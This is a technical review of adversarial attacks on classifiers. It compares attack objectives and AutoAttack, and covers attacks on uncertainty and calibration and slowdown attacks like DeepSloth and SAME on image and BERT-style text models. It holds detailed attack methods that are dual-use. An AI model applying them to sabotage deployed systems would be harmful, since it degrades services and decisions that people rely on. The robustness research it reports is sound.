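Changing the objective lowered average accuracy by about five percentage points, compared with one or two for changing the search method. Ten of the 43 classifiers account for the whole gap between cross-entropy and DLR, so the averages are misleading about a typical classifier. On the other 33, cross-entropy is slightly stronger on average. For example, on the CIFAR-10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained, the best fixed-step attack left an accuracy of 44.81% with cross-entropy, 45.77% with the margin and 46.30% with DLR.

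Cross-entropy sometimes fails completely. In the most extreme case, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left a classifier by Pang and colleagues, trained with a replacement for the usual loss, with 85.58% accuracy, while a version of DLR that targets specific wrong classes reduced it to zero. The margin objective is less prone to such failures, though it did about 21 points worse than DLR on one classifier and never beat it by more than five. Croce and Hein also compared the objectives on classifiers trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean size and found little difference.

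Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, distinguish two ways an objective can fail. It may be hard to optimise, as when its gradient vanishes, or it may be a poor proxy for success, so that an attack can fail even at the objective's true maximum. They call an objective consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Entropy can fail in both ways, because large logits can make its gradient vanish and its maximum is a tie between classes, which need not be a misclassification.

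Cross-entropy has an advantage against defences that add randomness to the classifier. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat Auto-PGD with DLR in all nine such cases that Croce and Hein tested. In one, it reduced accuracy to 7.19%, compared with 12.63% for DLR. They explain that a single misclassification is not enough against a random classifier, because its prediction may change on the next run. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the prediction flips, so the error is more likely to persist despite the noise than if the attack ended at a tie between classes.

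### AutoAttack

Because different objectives fail on different classifiers, Croce and Hein combined several attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes

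Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On 49 classifiers without randomness, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten percentage points. For one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy fell from the reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The DLR attack was the most reliable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best attack, whereas the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

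Some defences defeat every objective that needs gradients. One of the 49 classifiers uses k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a tiny change to the input can switch which values survive and make the output jump, so the gradients are no longer useful. On this classifier, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with DLR, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. Replacing either objective with entropy would not solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated test is enough and that attackers must adapt to each defence. This is compatible with Croce and Hein's presentation of AutoAttack as a minimum test.

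Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied another group of defences that seem robust until they are tested with AutoAttack, in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. These methods train a classifier on adversarial images and give extra weight to images near a boundary between classes. Most of them were more accurate than ordinary adversarial training against PGD with cross-entropy, but less accurate under the strongest attack.

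Kanai and colleagues found that the reason was the correct class's lead in the logits, which was close to zero for most training images. They also give a condition under which a prediction is safe. Suppose no change within the budget ε can move the logit of any class j by more than L_j ε. A prediction is then safe whenever its lead is larger than (L_y + L_k) ε, where y is the correct class and k is the class with the largest such constant. A small lead is easy to overturn. It also means that the output is already near a tie between two classes, where the entropy gradient differs most from the direction that changes the predicted class.

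### The Probability Margin Attack

Xie and colleagues tested their objective on 29 classifiers from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models. They used 100 steps, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs with 1,000 classes. The table averages their PGD results over the classifiers in each group.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin |
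|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.5% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.1% | 38.4% | 38.2% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet | 11 | 56.7% | 56.3% | 55.6% | 54.3% |

The probability margin was the strongest objective on all 29 classifiers, beating the next best by 0.03 to 1.56 points. The gaps are smaller than in Croce and Hein's comparison, perhaps because defences that defeat only cross-entropy attacks no longer reach the top of the leaderboard.

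On ImageNet, cross-entropy was stronger than DLR on eight of the 11 classifiers. Its average was worse because of one defence that mixes the outputs of several classifiers, against which cross-entropy left 67.55% accuracy and DLR 61.05%. Without that defence, average accuracy would be 55.6% under cross-entropy and 55.8% under DLR.

How the attacker takes each step can matter more than the choice between two good objectives. Xie and colleagues repeated part of the test, replacing signed steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step. PGD with cross-entropy left one CIFAR-10 classifier with 72.26% accuracy using Adam and 70.65% using signed steps. The margin and the probability margin were only 0.15 points apart on that classifier. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) instead found Adam helpful, reporting that attacks combining it with the margin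 objective converged faster than those using plain gradient steps or cross-entropy.

The full Probability Margin Attack has two stages. In the first 25 of its 100 steps, it either raises p_m or lowers p_y, and in the remaining steps it maximises p_m − p_y. Each stage starts with large steps and gradually shrinks them. The classifiers' accuracy under the attack was within 0.4 points of their accuracy under AutoAttack on all 29 classifiers, and slightly lower on a few. On 10,000 images and one ImageNet classifier, the attack took 718 seconds, compared with 22,328 for AutoAttack.

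These rankings depend on how the budget works. Le and colleagues compared Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR on 18 classifiers. In their detailed test of one classifier per dataset, with the usual limit on every image, DLR gave the stronger attack each time. On CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy fell to 28.85% with DLR and 33.55% with cross-entropy.

They then let the attacker share one budget across all the images, changing some by more than ε and others not at all. With a limit on the root-mean-square change, cross-entropy was stronger on average for every dataset, with 40.41% against 43.40% on CIFAR-10. A shared budget favours attacks that find errors close to the original image, because smaller changes leave more of the budget for other images.

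### Objectives that need no label

Entropy is one of several objectives that an attacker can compute without knowing the correct class. Another is the KL divergence between the model's prediction for the original image, p₀, and its prediction for the altered image, p:

KL(p₀||p) = −Σ p₀ᵢ log pᵢ − H(p₀)

Because p₀ is fixed, maximising this objective is the same as maximising cross-entropy with p₀ as a soft label. Virtual adversarial training uses it to generate adversarial images, with the aim of improving a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, including images without labels. TRADES, a defence that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, also uses it to generate adversarial images, and trains the classifier to give similar predictions before and after the attack. The table compares this objective with entropy and with a third that uses the model's original prediction, cat, as the label.

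| Output for cat, dog, fox | Entropy | KL from the original | Cross-entropy with cat as label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (original) | 0.802 | 0 | 0.357 |
| 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.355 | 0.19 | 0.097 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 0.297 | 1.099 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.626 | 1.609 |
| 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.394 | 1.616 | 2.996 |

Unlike entropy, the other two objectives are much higher for a confident error than for a tie, so maximizing them does not push the search from such an error back toward a tie. A weakness specific to KL divergence is that it also increases when the model becomes more confident in the original answer, as the second row shows. This increase is small if the model was already confident. Moving from (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) to 99.9% for cat gives a divergence of 0.04, while the error in the fourth row would give 1.48.

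The KL objective also gives the attacker no direction at the start. Its weight on each logit is the difference between the new probability and the original one, which is zero at the original image. An attacker can add random noise first, but the noise then determines the initial direction. The next step moves the probability of cat further in whichever direction the noise moved it, down from 0.69 or up from 0.71. Entropy avoids this problem because its gradient at the original image is zero only if the prediction is already uniform.

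Virtual adversarial training avoids the zero gradient by using the power method to estimate the direction of greatest curvature. According to *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, one round of the power method is enough when the aim is ordinary accuracy. For robustness, the paper keeps the objective but replaces the power method with ten steps of PGD, and its classifiers clearly outperform those from virtual adversarial training. This is evidence that a stronger search makes the KL objective more useful in training. The comparison does not measure how often a KL attack flips predictions compared with attacks that use the other objectives.

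The third option, using the model's own predictions as labels, also works at scale. Xie and colleagues applied it to a million captioned web images without class labels, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's original prediction. On five ImageNet classifiers, the Probability Margin Attack changed between 3.56 and 11.86 percentage points more predictions than PGD with cross-entropy.

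Croce and Hein, Xie and colleagues, and Le and colleagues did not include entropy in their comparisons of attack objectives, so their results cannot show where it would rank. The calculations above predict specific weaknesses, but an objective with known flaws can still work, as cross-entropy did on 33 classifiers.

### Entropy as an added term

Entropy can also be one part of a larger objective. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2020) proposes training classifiers to minimise

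−log p_y − λ H(p)

where λ sets the strength of the entropy term. The training rewards correct but less confident predictions. When the paper combines this with adversarial training, the simulated attacker maximises the same expression, so it tries to lower the probability of the correct class and to lower the entropy as well. It is looking for confident errors, the opposite of what an entropy attack produces.

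Whether subtracting entropy helps an attacker depends on how far the prediction is from a flip. With two classes, where p is the probability of the correct class and d its lead in logits, the weight on the correct logit is

−(1 − p)(1 − λpd)

With λ = 1, this is positive whenever p is above about 0.78. The attacker would then make a confident correct prediction even more confident, because that is the quickest way to reduce entropy. A smaller λ raises this threshold.

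Subtracting entropy is useful when the top two classes are nearly tied. At probabilities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 for cat, dog and fox, subtracting the entropy weights from the cross-entropy weights gives −0.48, 0.50 and −0.03, which is nearly a margin attack toward dog. Adding them gives −0.62, 0.38 and 0.25, so more of the push goes to fox.

Adding entropy is mostly harmless far from a tie, where the entropy and cross-entropy gradients nearly agree. An attacker could therefore use entropy only in the early steps and then switch to a margin objective. The Probability Margin Attack similarly changes its objective partway, but Xie and colleagues did not try entropy in its first stage.

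## Attacks that target the uncertainty estimate and leave the answer alone

An entropy attack tends to end near a tie between classes, so it is an unreliable way to cause misclassifications. But some systems use a classifier's uncertainty to decide what to do with its answer, and an attacker can damage such a system without changing any predicted class.

### Systems that act on uncertainty

An abstaining classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and passes the other inputs to an expert or leaves them unanswered. The usual confidence score is the probability of the predicted class. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe such a system by its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its selective risk (the error rate among those answers). In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier has an accuracy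 of about 95% when it answers every image, and 99.5% when it answers only the 80% it is most confident about.

This benefit depends on how the confidence scores rank the inputs. Suppose a classifier labels five photographs with confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and only the last label is wrong. An attacker then raises the last confidence to 0.99 and changes nothing else.

| Photographs answered | Selective risk before | Selective risk after |
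|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 4% | 46% |

Accuracy on all five photographs is still 80%, but abstaining now makes the system worse. The average in the last row is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, a common measure of how well a confidence score ranks predictions.

People and filters also act on uncertainty estimates. A doctor may spend more time on the tumour outlines that a program marks as doubtful. Police officers monitoring a crowd may ignore a headcount with a wide margin of error, which poor light can cause. A filter for unfamiliar inputs discards images with high uncertainty, since they may show something absent from the training data.

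### The two directions of attack

Ledda and colleagues describe both ways of manipulating uncertainty with one formula:

minimise γ · U(x + δ) over all changes δ within the budget

U is any measure of uncertainty, and γ is either 1 or −1. An overconfidence attack (γ = 1) lowers the uncertainty, and an underconfidence attack (γ = −1) raises it. If U is entropy, the underconfidence attack is the entropy maximisation described in the earlier sections.

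An overconfidence attack makes wrong answers look reliable. In the crowd example, officers would trust a count that is too low. An underconfidence attack makes every answer look doubtful, so users either ignore the system or check everything by hand. There is no correct value of uncertainty to compare an estimate with, so Ledda and colleagues define success statistically. Uncertainty should be higher where errors are more likely, and an attack succeeds when it makes this no longer true.

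Maximising entropy can change the predicted class, whereas minimising it reinforces the existing prediction. Minimising entropy reverses the signs of the entropy weights, so an overconfidence attack on the cat photograph raises the score for cat and lowers the scores for the other two classes.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, implement both directions with cross-entropy. To lower uncertainty, they minimise −log of the predicted class's probability. To raise it, they minimise the cross-entropy with a uniform target:

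−(1/K) Σ log pⱼ = log K + KL(uniform||p)

This objective has the same optimum as entropy but reverses the arguments of the KL divergence. The attack weights logit j by 1/K − pⱼ, which gives the following values for cat, dog and fox.

| Objective | Weights at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Weights at (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise entropy | −0.312, 0.162, 0.150 | −0.087, 0.061, 0.026 |
| Match a uniform target | −0.367, 0.133, 0.233 | −0.647, 0.318, 0.328 |

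The uniform target keeps a strong gradient when the classifier is confident, whereas an entropy attack can stop because its gradient vanishes. The uniform target pushes fox, the least likely class, upward the most, so it is poorly suited to flipping the prediction but suits an attacker who only wants to increase uncertainty.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

A model can be uncertain because the data are noisy or ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has learned too little (epistemic uncertainty). The 2024 paper by Ledda and colleagues gives an example of each. For aleatoric uncertainty, a handwritten "5" can look so much like an "S" that even an expert in handwriting couldn't tell them apart. For epistemic uncertainty, someone who knows nothing about mushrooms can't tell whether one is poisonous, but could learn to.

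A single network produces one distribution per image, and researchers usually treat the entropy of that distribution as a measure of data noise. Estimating the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge requires several predictions for the same image. A deep ensemble gets them from networks trained from different random starting points, while Monte Carlo dropout gets them by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. If the predictions disagree, the training data was not enough to determine the answer.

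The entropy of an averaged prediction combines the uncertainty within each network's prediction and the disagreement between networks. Suppose two networks each give cat and dog a probability of 0.5. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693 nats. If one network is instead certain of cat and the other of dog, the average and its entropy are the same, but all the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The average of the two networks' separate entropies is 0.693 nats in the first case and zero in the second, so it distinguishes them.

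Entropy can be low on an image unlike anything in the training data. Ledda and colleagues tested how well entropy identifies unfamiliar images for six CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Without an attack, the scores were 0.82 to 0.84 for photographs of ten new classes. Handwritten digits look much less like the training photographs, but five of the classifiers scored only 0.60 to 0.78 on them. They suggest this is because entropy measures data noise. The sixth classifier, however, scored 0.94 on the digits.

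The distinction also affects what an attacker can change. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, study models that keep a whole distribution over plausible parameter values and average their predictions over it. In their simplest case, a linear regression with two inputs, the variance of a prediction is

σ² + xᵀΛ⁻¹x

The noise σ² is the same for every input. The other term, which represents missing knowledge, grows as x moves away from the training data and shrinks as the data accumulate, because Λ grows. With σ² = 1 and 700 training examples, moving an input from a distance of 1 to a distance of 3 from the centre of the data raises the variance only from about 1.001 to 1.013. With ten examples, it rises from about 1.09 to 1.82. Arce and colleagues therefore expected little effect with the large sample and used ten data points to study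 the attack. An attack still succeeded with 1,000 data points when the two input variables were almost perfectly correlated, because the data contained little information about some combinations of them.

The paper's conclusion that changing the inputs cannot affect uncertainty from noise holds for this regression, where the noise is constant, but not for a classifier, whose entropy depends on the image. An attacker can alter an image of a clear "5" so that the classifier's output has the high entropy expected for an ambiguous one.

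### Overconfidence in classification and segmentation

Ledda and colleagues implemented only the overconfidence attack in their 2023 paper. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10 classifiers with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and compared three objectives:

- reducing the variance between the predictions of an ensemble or of repeated dropout runs
- raising the probability of the class the model already predicts
- raising the probability of the most likely wrong class

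With dropout, raising the predicted class's score worked best for reducing both variance and entropy. Neither this attack nor minimising the variance reduced accuracy. Raising a wrong class's score first increased the uncertainty and then reduced it, because the two classes have to become equally likely before the model can become confident in the wrong one.

Deep ensembles did worst. Their variance started close to that of networks trained with dropout, but at 8/255 it fell to around 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than a single network, and larger ensembles more resilient than smaller ones. The two results are compatible because an ensemble may be harder to attack than one ordinary network but easier to attack than a network with dropout.

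Ledda and colleagues also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images from CIFAR-100, which the classifiers had not been trained on, and attacked the CIFAR-100 images. A system that rejects the most uncertain images first should reject the CIFAR-100 images before the CIFAR-10 images. As the attack budget grew, the system instead rejected the CIFAR-10 images first, although it could classify them.

The last experiment used semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. With a budget of 2/255, minimising the variance reduced the uncertainty overall but was less effective along the edges of objects, where the predicted class has to change abruptly. Pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, reduced both kinds of uncertainty across the image. However, this also relabels the objects as background, so the answer changes. The paper illustrates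 these results with two photographs, which show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

### Raising and lowering entropy on digits and letters

Arce and colleagues attacked a small Bayesian classifier of handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of ten units each. They tested it on digits from the MNIST dataset and on notMNIST, a set of letters from A to J in a similar format. Before the attack, the classifier's entropy was mostly low for digits and higher for letters, so a filter could use entropy to tell them apart. They aimed to erase this difference by raising the entropy for digits and lowering it for letters.

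The paper changes entropy indirectly, using two objectives. One minimises the squared distance between the averaged prediction and a target distribution, and the other minimises KL(target||prediction). An attack that raises entropy uses a uniform target. An attack that lowers entropy with the KL objective uses a target that puts all the probability on one class.

Under both objectives, raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering the entropy of letters. At the largest budget, a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the attack on digits left the classifier nearly useless for detecting unfamiliar images. The attack on letters at the same budget also nearly removed the difference in entropy. Because the attacks raised entropy only on digits and lowered it only on letters, the letters themselves may account for some of the extra difficulty.

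To test the effect on a filter, Arce and colleagues mixed equal numbers of digits and letters, kept the images with the lowest entropy, and measured accuracy on them. Before the attack, accuracy was high because the filter kept mainly digits. After the attack, accuracy dropped sharply regardless of the share of images kept. They attribute the drop to letters passing the filter. Some digits may also have changed class, because neither objective holds the predicted class fixed and a nearly uniform prediction is easy to flip.

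### Damaging the ranking without changing accuracy

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack keeps the predicted class fixed. It takes a single signed-gradient step that lowers the probability of the predicted class if the prediction is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the predicted class, the attacker halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the image unaltered if every attempt fails.

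The attack was tested on ImageNet classifiers. In the black-box version, the attacker computes the gradient from ten other ResNet50 networks and queries the target only for its predicted class. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as an average error rate. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, just over one step out of 255.

| Classifier | Accuracy, before and after | AURC before | Black-box | White-box | Worst possible |
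|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 55.3% | 55.8% |

The last column is calculated from the error rate e. In the worst ranking, every error has higher confidence than every correct answer. The selective risk is then 1 up to a coverage of e and e/c at any higher coverage c, so its average over all coverages is e(1 + log(1/e)). The white-box attack on EfficientNetB0 comes within half a percentage point of this limit. Almost every prediction was wrong among the 20% of images on which the attacked classifier was most confident.

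An experiment by Galil and El-Yaniv comes close to comparing entropy with cross-entropy as attack objectives. They tested classifiers that use Monte Carlo dropout and take the entropy of the averaged prediction as their confidence score. One attack targeted this entropy directly, and the other targeted the probability of the predicted class in an ordinary run without dropout. Lowering a probability p moves the pixels in the same direction as raising −log p, so for correct predictions the second attack is a cross-entropy step. The entropy attack did slightly more damage at small perturbation budgets, but the probability attack did significantly more at larger ones, even though the confidence score was based on entropy. They speculate that the probability gives more direct control over the margin between classes. However, the two attacks also differ in their use of dropout, which could account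 for some of the difference in damage.

The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, a classifier with a separate output that determines whether it answers. In one version, the error rate among accepted images rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when the attack targeted that output, and to 8.29% when it targeted the class probability instead.

### Calibration attacks

Confidence values can rank predictions correctly and still be too high or too low. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, its predictions with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. If 100 predictions have 90% confidence and 90 are correct, the ECE is zero. If an attacker then lowers each confidence to 50% without changing the answers, the ECE rises to 0.4.

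Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, test four attacks that change confidence but keep the predicted class:

- underconfidence, which shrinks the gap in probability between the predicted class and the runner-up
- overconfidence, which raises the probability of the predicted class
- maximum miscalibration, which lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones
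- random confidence, which moves each image towards a randomly chosen confidence level

The underconfidence attack maximises the probability margin used by Xie and colleagues, with the model's own prediction as the label, but stops before the margin turns positive. The table gives black-box results on CIFAR-100 for a convolutional network (ResNet-50, 88.1% accuracy) and a vision transformer (ViT, 93.5% accuracy).

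| Attack | ResNet-50 confidence | ResNet-50 ECE | ViT confidence | ViT ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | 88.2% | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 40.4% | 0.572 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 97.4% | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 | 43.1% | 0.616 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 | 47.1% | 0.549 |

Overconfidence does little harm here because most predictions are correct. It even improves the transformer's calibration, because that model had been underconfident.

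Obadinma and colleagues prove that maximum miscalibration can raise the ECE to at most 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. For ResNet-50 this limit is 0.991, far above the measured 0.606. They attribute the gap to the limited number of iterations, but the objective probably contributes. The attack stops once the top two classes are within 0.01 of each other, which can happen while the confidence is still almost 50%. If every correct prediction ended at 50% and every wrong one at 100%, the ECE would be 0.56, close to the measured value. An entropy objective would keep pushing the probability of each of the 100 classes towards 1%. This pull towards a uniform distribution hinders misclassification but could be an advantage here, although they do not test an entropy objective.

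Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For images that ResNet-50 classified with about 90% confidence, an attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower the confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by about as much. Starting from 80%, the averages were 6.5 and 9.8. The softmax explains at least part of this. With two classes, moving from 90% confidence to 80% changes the gap between the logits by 0.81, while moving to 99% changes it by 2.40. Starting from 80%, the gap changes by 0.54 to reach 70% and 0.81 to reach 90%, so the two directions differ less, as they did in the experiment.

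### What it costs to hold the answer fixed

Keeping the predicted class helps hide the attack, because a company that monitors only its model's accuracy won't notice it. It also limits how much of the perturbation budget the attack can use. When Galil and El-Yaniv allowed a change of 0.05 in their black-box tests, the average step that preserved the class was only 0.021 to 0.029. Some of the budget goes unused because the attack halves its step each time the class changes. If the largest step that preserved an image's class were 49% of the budget, the attack would try 100% and 50%, then use 25%. Galil and El-Yaniv expect smaller reductions or an iterative search to use more of the budget.

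Obadinma and colleagues use an iterative search. The attacker discards any trial change that alters the predicted class and continues from the last acceptable image. Like the halving rule, this check requires access to the target model's predictions. An attacker who can check only a substitute model may change the target's answers.

One transfer experiment suggests that an attack meant to lower only confidence also made many answers wrong. It used PGD to make underconfidence images against a vision transformer, then tested them on an ensemble of that transformer and ResNet-50. The ensemble's average confidence fell from 92.0% to 63.7%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the ensemble's accuracy must have been at least 89.2% before the attack and at most 68.5% after it.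 The ECE stayed low because accuracy fell along with confidence.

Attacks that treat correct and wrong predictions differently need the true labels, which Galil and El-Yaniv suggest getting from another accurate model. An attack that lowers confidence on every image doesn't need them. Labels are also unnecessary if the attacker doesn't care which predictions are correct. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence whenever it approves a loan and lower it whenever it refuses one.

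## Raising uncertainty to keep a model computing

Some neural networks stop computing once their uncertainty is low enough, so they answer easy inputs after a few layers and run in full only when uncertainty stays high. An attacker who raises the uncertainty can make such a network slower and more expensive to run, even if its answer stays correct. In *Energy-Latency Attacks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) survey attacks that increase a model's running time or energy use. They note that changing the objective is enough to turn many existing attacks on accuracy into attacks of this kind.

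### Networks that can stop early

A multi-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, attached to its intermediate layers. At each exit, the network either returns that exit's prediction or continues to the next layers. One common rule is to stop at the first exit where the prediction's entropy is below a threshold. Another is to stop when the top class's probability is above a threshold. The table applies an entropy threshold of 0.4 nats to four possible outputs for the cat photograph.

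| Output for cat, dog, fox | Entropy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.350 | stops and answers cat |
| 0.07, 0.91, 0.02 | 0.350 | stops and answers dog |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.802 | continues |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | continues |

A confident error saves as much computing as a confident correct answer. In the third row, the network continues even though cat has a clear lead, so the attacker doesn't need to change the predicted class or even create a tie. If two classes tie for first place, neither can have a probability above 50%, so the entropy is at least log 2, or 0.693 nats. A tie therefore keeps the network from stopping at any exit with an entropy threshold below 0.693 nats or a confidence threshold above 50%.

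### DeepSloth

*A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepSloth, an attack that slows down multi-exit image classifiers. It uses PGD to minimise the cross-entropy between a uniform target and the prediction at each exit, summed over the exits. Ledda and colleagues later used the same target for their underconfidence attack.

A uniform target suits this task better than entropy because the attacker has to change several exits at once. The uniform target gives more influence on each step to the confident exits, where the network would stop, while an entropy objective would favor exits that are already unsure.

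Hong and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Three were standard image classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet) with added exits that use the confidence rule. The fourth, MSDNet, was designed with exits and uses the entropy rule. The budget was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under 8/255.

Efficacy, the score used to measure the savings, is the area under a curve that shows what share of inputs has stopped by each point in the computation. It is roughly the average share of the full computation that the network saves. If half the inputs stop after 20% of the computation and the rest run to the end, the efficacy is about 0.4. The table gives results for the VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10.

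| Attack | Efficacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 89% |
| PGD on the final output | 0.79 | 29% |
| PGD averaged over all exits | 0.85 | 10% |
| DeepSloth | 0.01 | 13% |
| DeepSloth, favouring the correct class | 0.02 | 81% |
| DeepSloth, favouring a wrong class | 0.01 | 4% |

The two ordinary PGD attacks made the network wrong but slightly faster. According to Hong and colleagues, PGD on the final output leaves the early layers mostly undisturbed, so the early exits remain confident. They say the averaged version affects all the exits but makes them confidently wrong, as in the second row of the toy example. On the ResNet-56 network, the averaged attack raised efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82 while accuracy fell from 87% to 1%.

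DeepSloth reduced efficacy by 90 to 100% on the VGG-16, MobileNet and MSDNet networks, on both datasets. Accuracy also fell to between 12% and 17% on CIFAR-10 and between 2% and 7% on Tiny ImageNet, although the objective doesn't reward errors. The last two rows of the table show that an attacker can avoid this loss of accuracy by using a slightly uneven target, which reduces uncertainty very little. With three classes, for example, a target of (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) still makes cat the most likely class, and its entropy is less than 0.002 nats below the maximum.

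Making a separate perturbation for each image usually takes the attacker more computation than it adds for the victim. Hong and colleagues therefore also tested a universal perturbation, which an attacker makes once and can add to any image, but it was much weaker. Their introduction reports that reusable perturbations reduced efficacy by 5 to 45%. The detailed results are 3 to 21% for a perturbation that covers all images and 8 to 50% for one made for a single class. Random noise of the same size reduced efficacy by at most about 3%.

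The attack can be worthwhile if the later layers run on another machine. In one experiment, a small device ran MSDNet up to the first exit and sent uncertain images to a cloud server. DeepSloth raised the share of images sent from 5% to 96% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 99.97% on Tiny ImageNet. Average latency rose from 0.5 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 milliseconds on Tiny ImageNet to about 11 milliseconds on both.

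Hong and colleagues summarise this as a 1.5- to 5-fold amplification. Gu, Gao and colleagues explain in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) that this figure compares the added latency with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image. Compared with the normal latency, the increase is about 22-fold on CIFAR-10 and 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet.

The attack is less effective when the attacker has to use a substitute model. Images made against MSDNet reduced the VGG-16 network's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, but images made against the VGG-16 network reduced MSDNet's only from 0.89 to 0.87. The attack also transfers somewhat to SkipNet, which has no exits but skips layers based on its internal activations. SkipNet normally saves about 50% of its computation, and DeepSloth images made against MSDNet cut the savings to about 32%.

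### Text classifiers and the patience rule

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, adapted the idea to text classifiers with an attack called SAME. The attack had to handle a third stopping rule, patience, which stops the network once enough consecutive exits predict the same class. High entropy doesn't always defeat this rule. If every exit outputs (0.36, 0.33, 0.31), the entropy is close to the maximum, but they all predict cat, so the network stops.

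SAME therefore combines two terms. The first pushes every exit's output towards the uniform distribution, as in DeepSloth. The second gives each exit a target class that differs from the previous exit's target. For example, if every exit currently ranks cat first and dog second, the targets are dog for the first exit, cat for the second, dog for the third, and so on. The attack also adjusts the weight of each exit during the search, depending on where the network stops.

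The attacker may change up to 10% of the words, by replacing whole words or making small spelling changes. Chen and colleagues tested networks with entropy and patience rules on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. SAME removed about 80% of the efficiency gain on average. A 12-layer network with the entropy rule normally used an average of five layers to classify the sentiment of sentences, but nearly 11 after SAME replaced some of the words.

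Accuracy on this task fell from 90% to 64%. The task has only two classes, so guessing would give about 50%. When Chen and colleagues added a reward for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 24% without any change in speed. As with DeepSloth, the attacker can control slowdown and errors separately to a large extent.

The disagreement term may not be necessary. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar attack, WAFFLE, with a single objective that pushes every exit's output towards a uniform distribution. It measures the distance to uniform by summing the absolute differences in probability instead of using entropy or cross-entropy. On the same sentiment task, WAFFLE reduced the efficacy of a network with the patience rule from 0.37 to 0.08. When classes are nearly tied, small differences between exits can change which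 class comes first, so a uniform target may produce disagreement as a side effect.

WAFFLE reuses the search procedure of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words to cause errors, so the two objectives can be compared directly. On the task of judging whether two questions have the same meaning, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an entropy-rule network from 92% to 67% but raised the network's efficacy from 0.36 to 0.40. WAFFLE reduced accuracy almost as much, to 69%, and lowered efficacy to 0.22.

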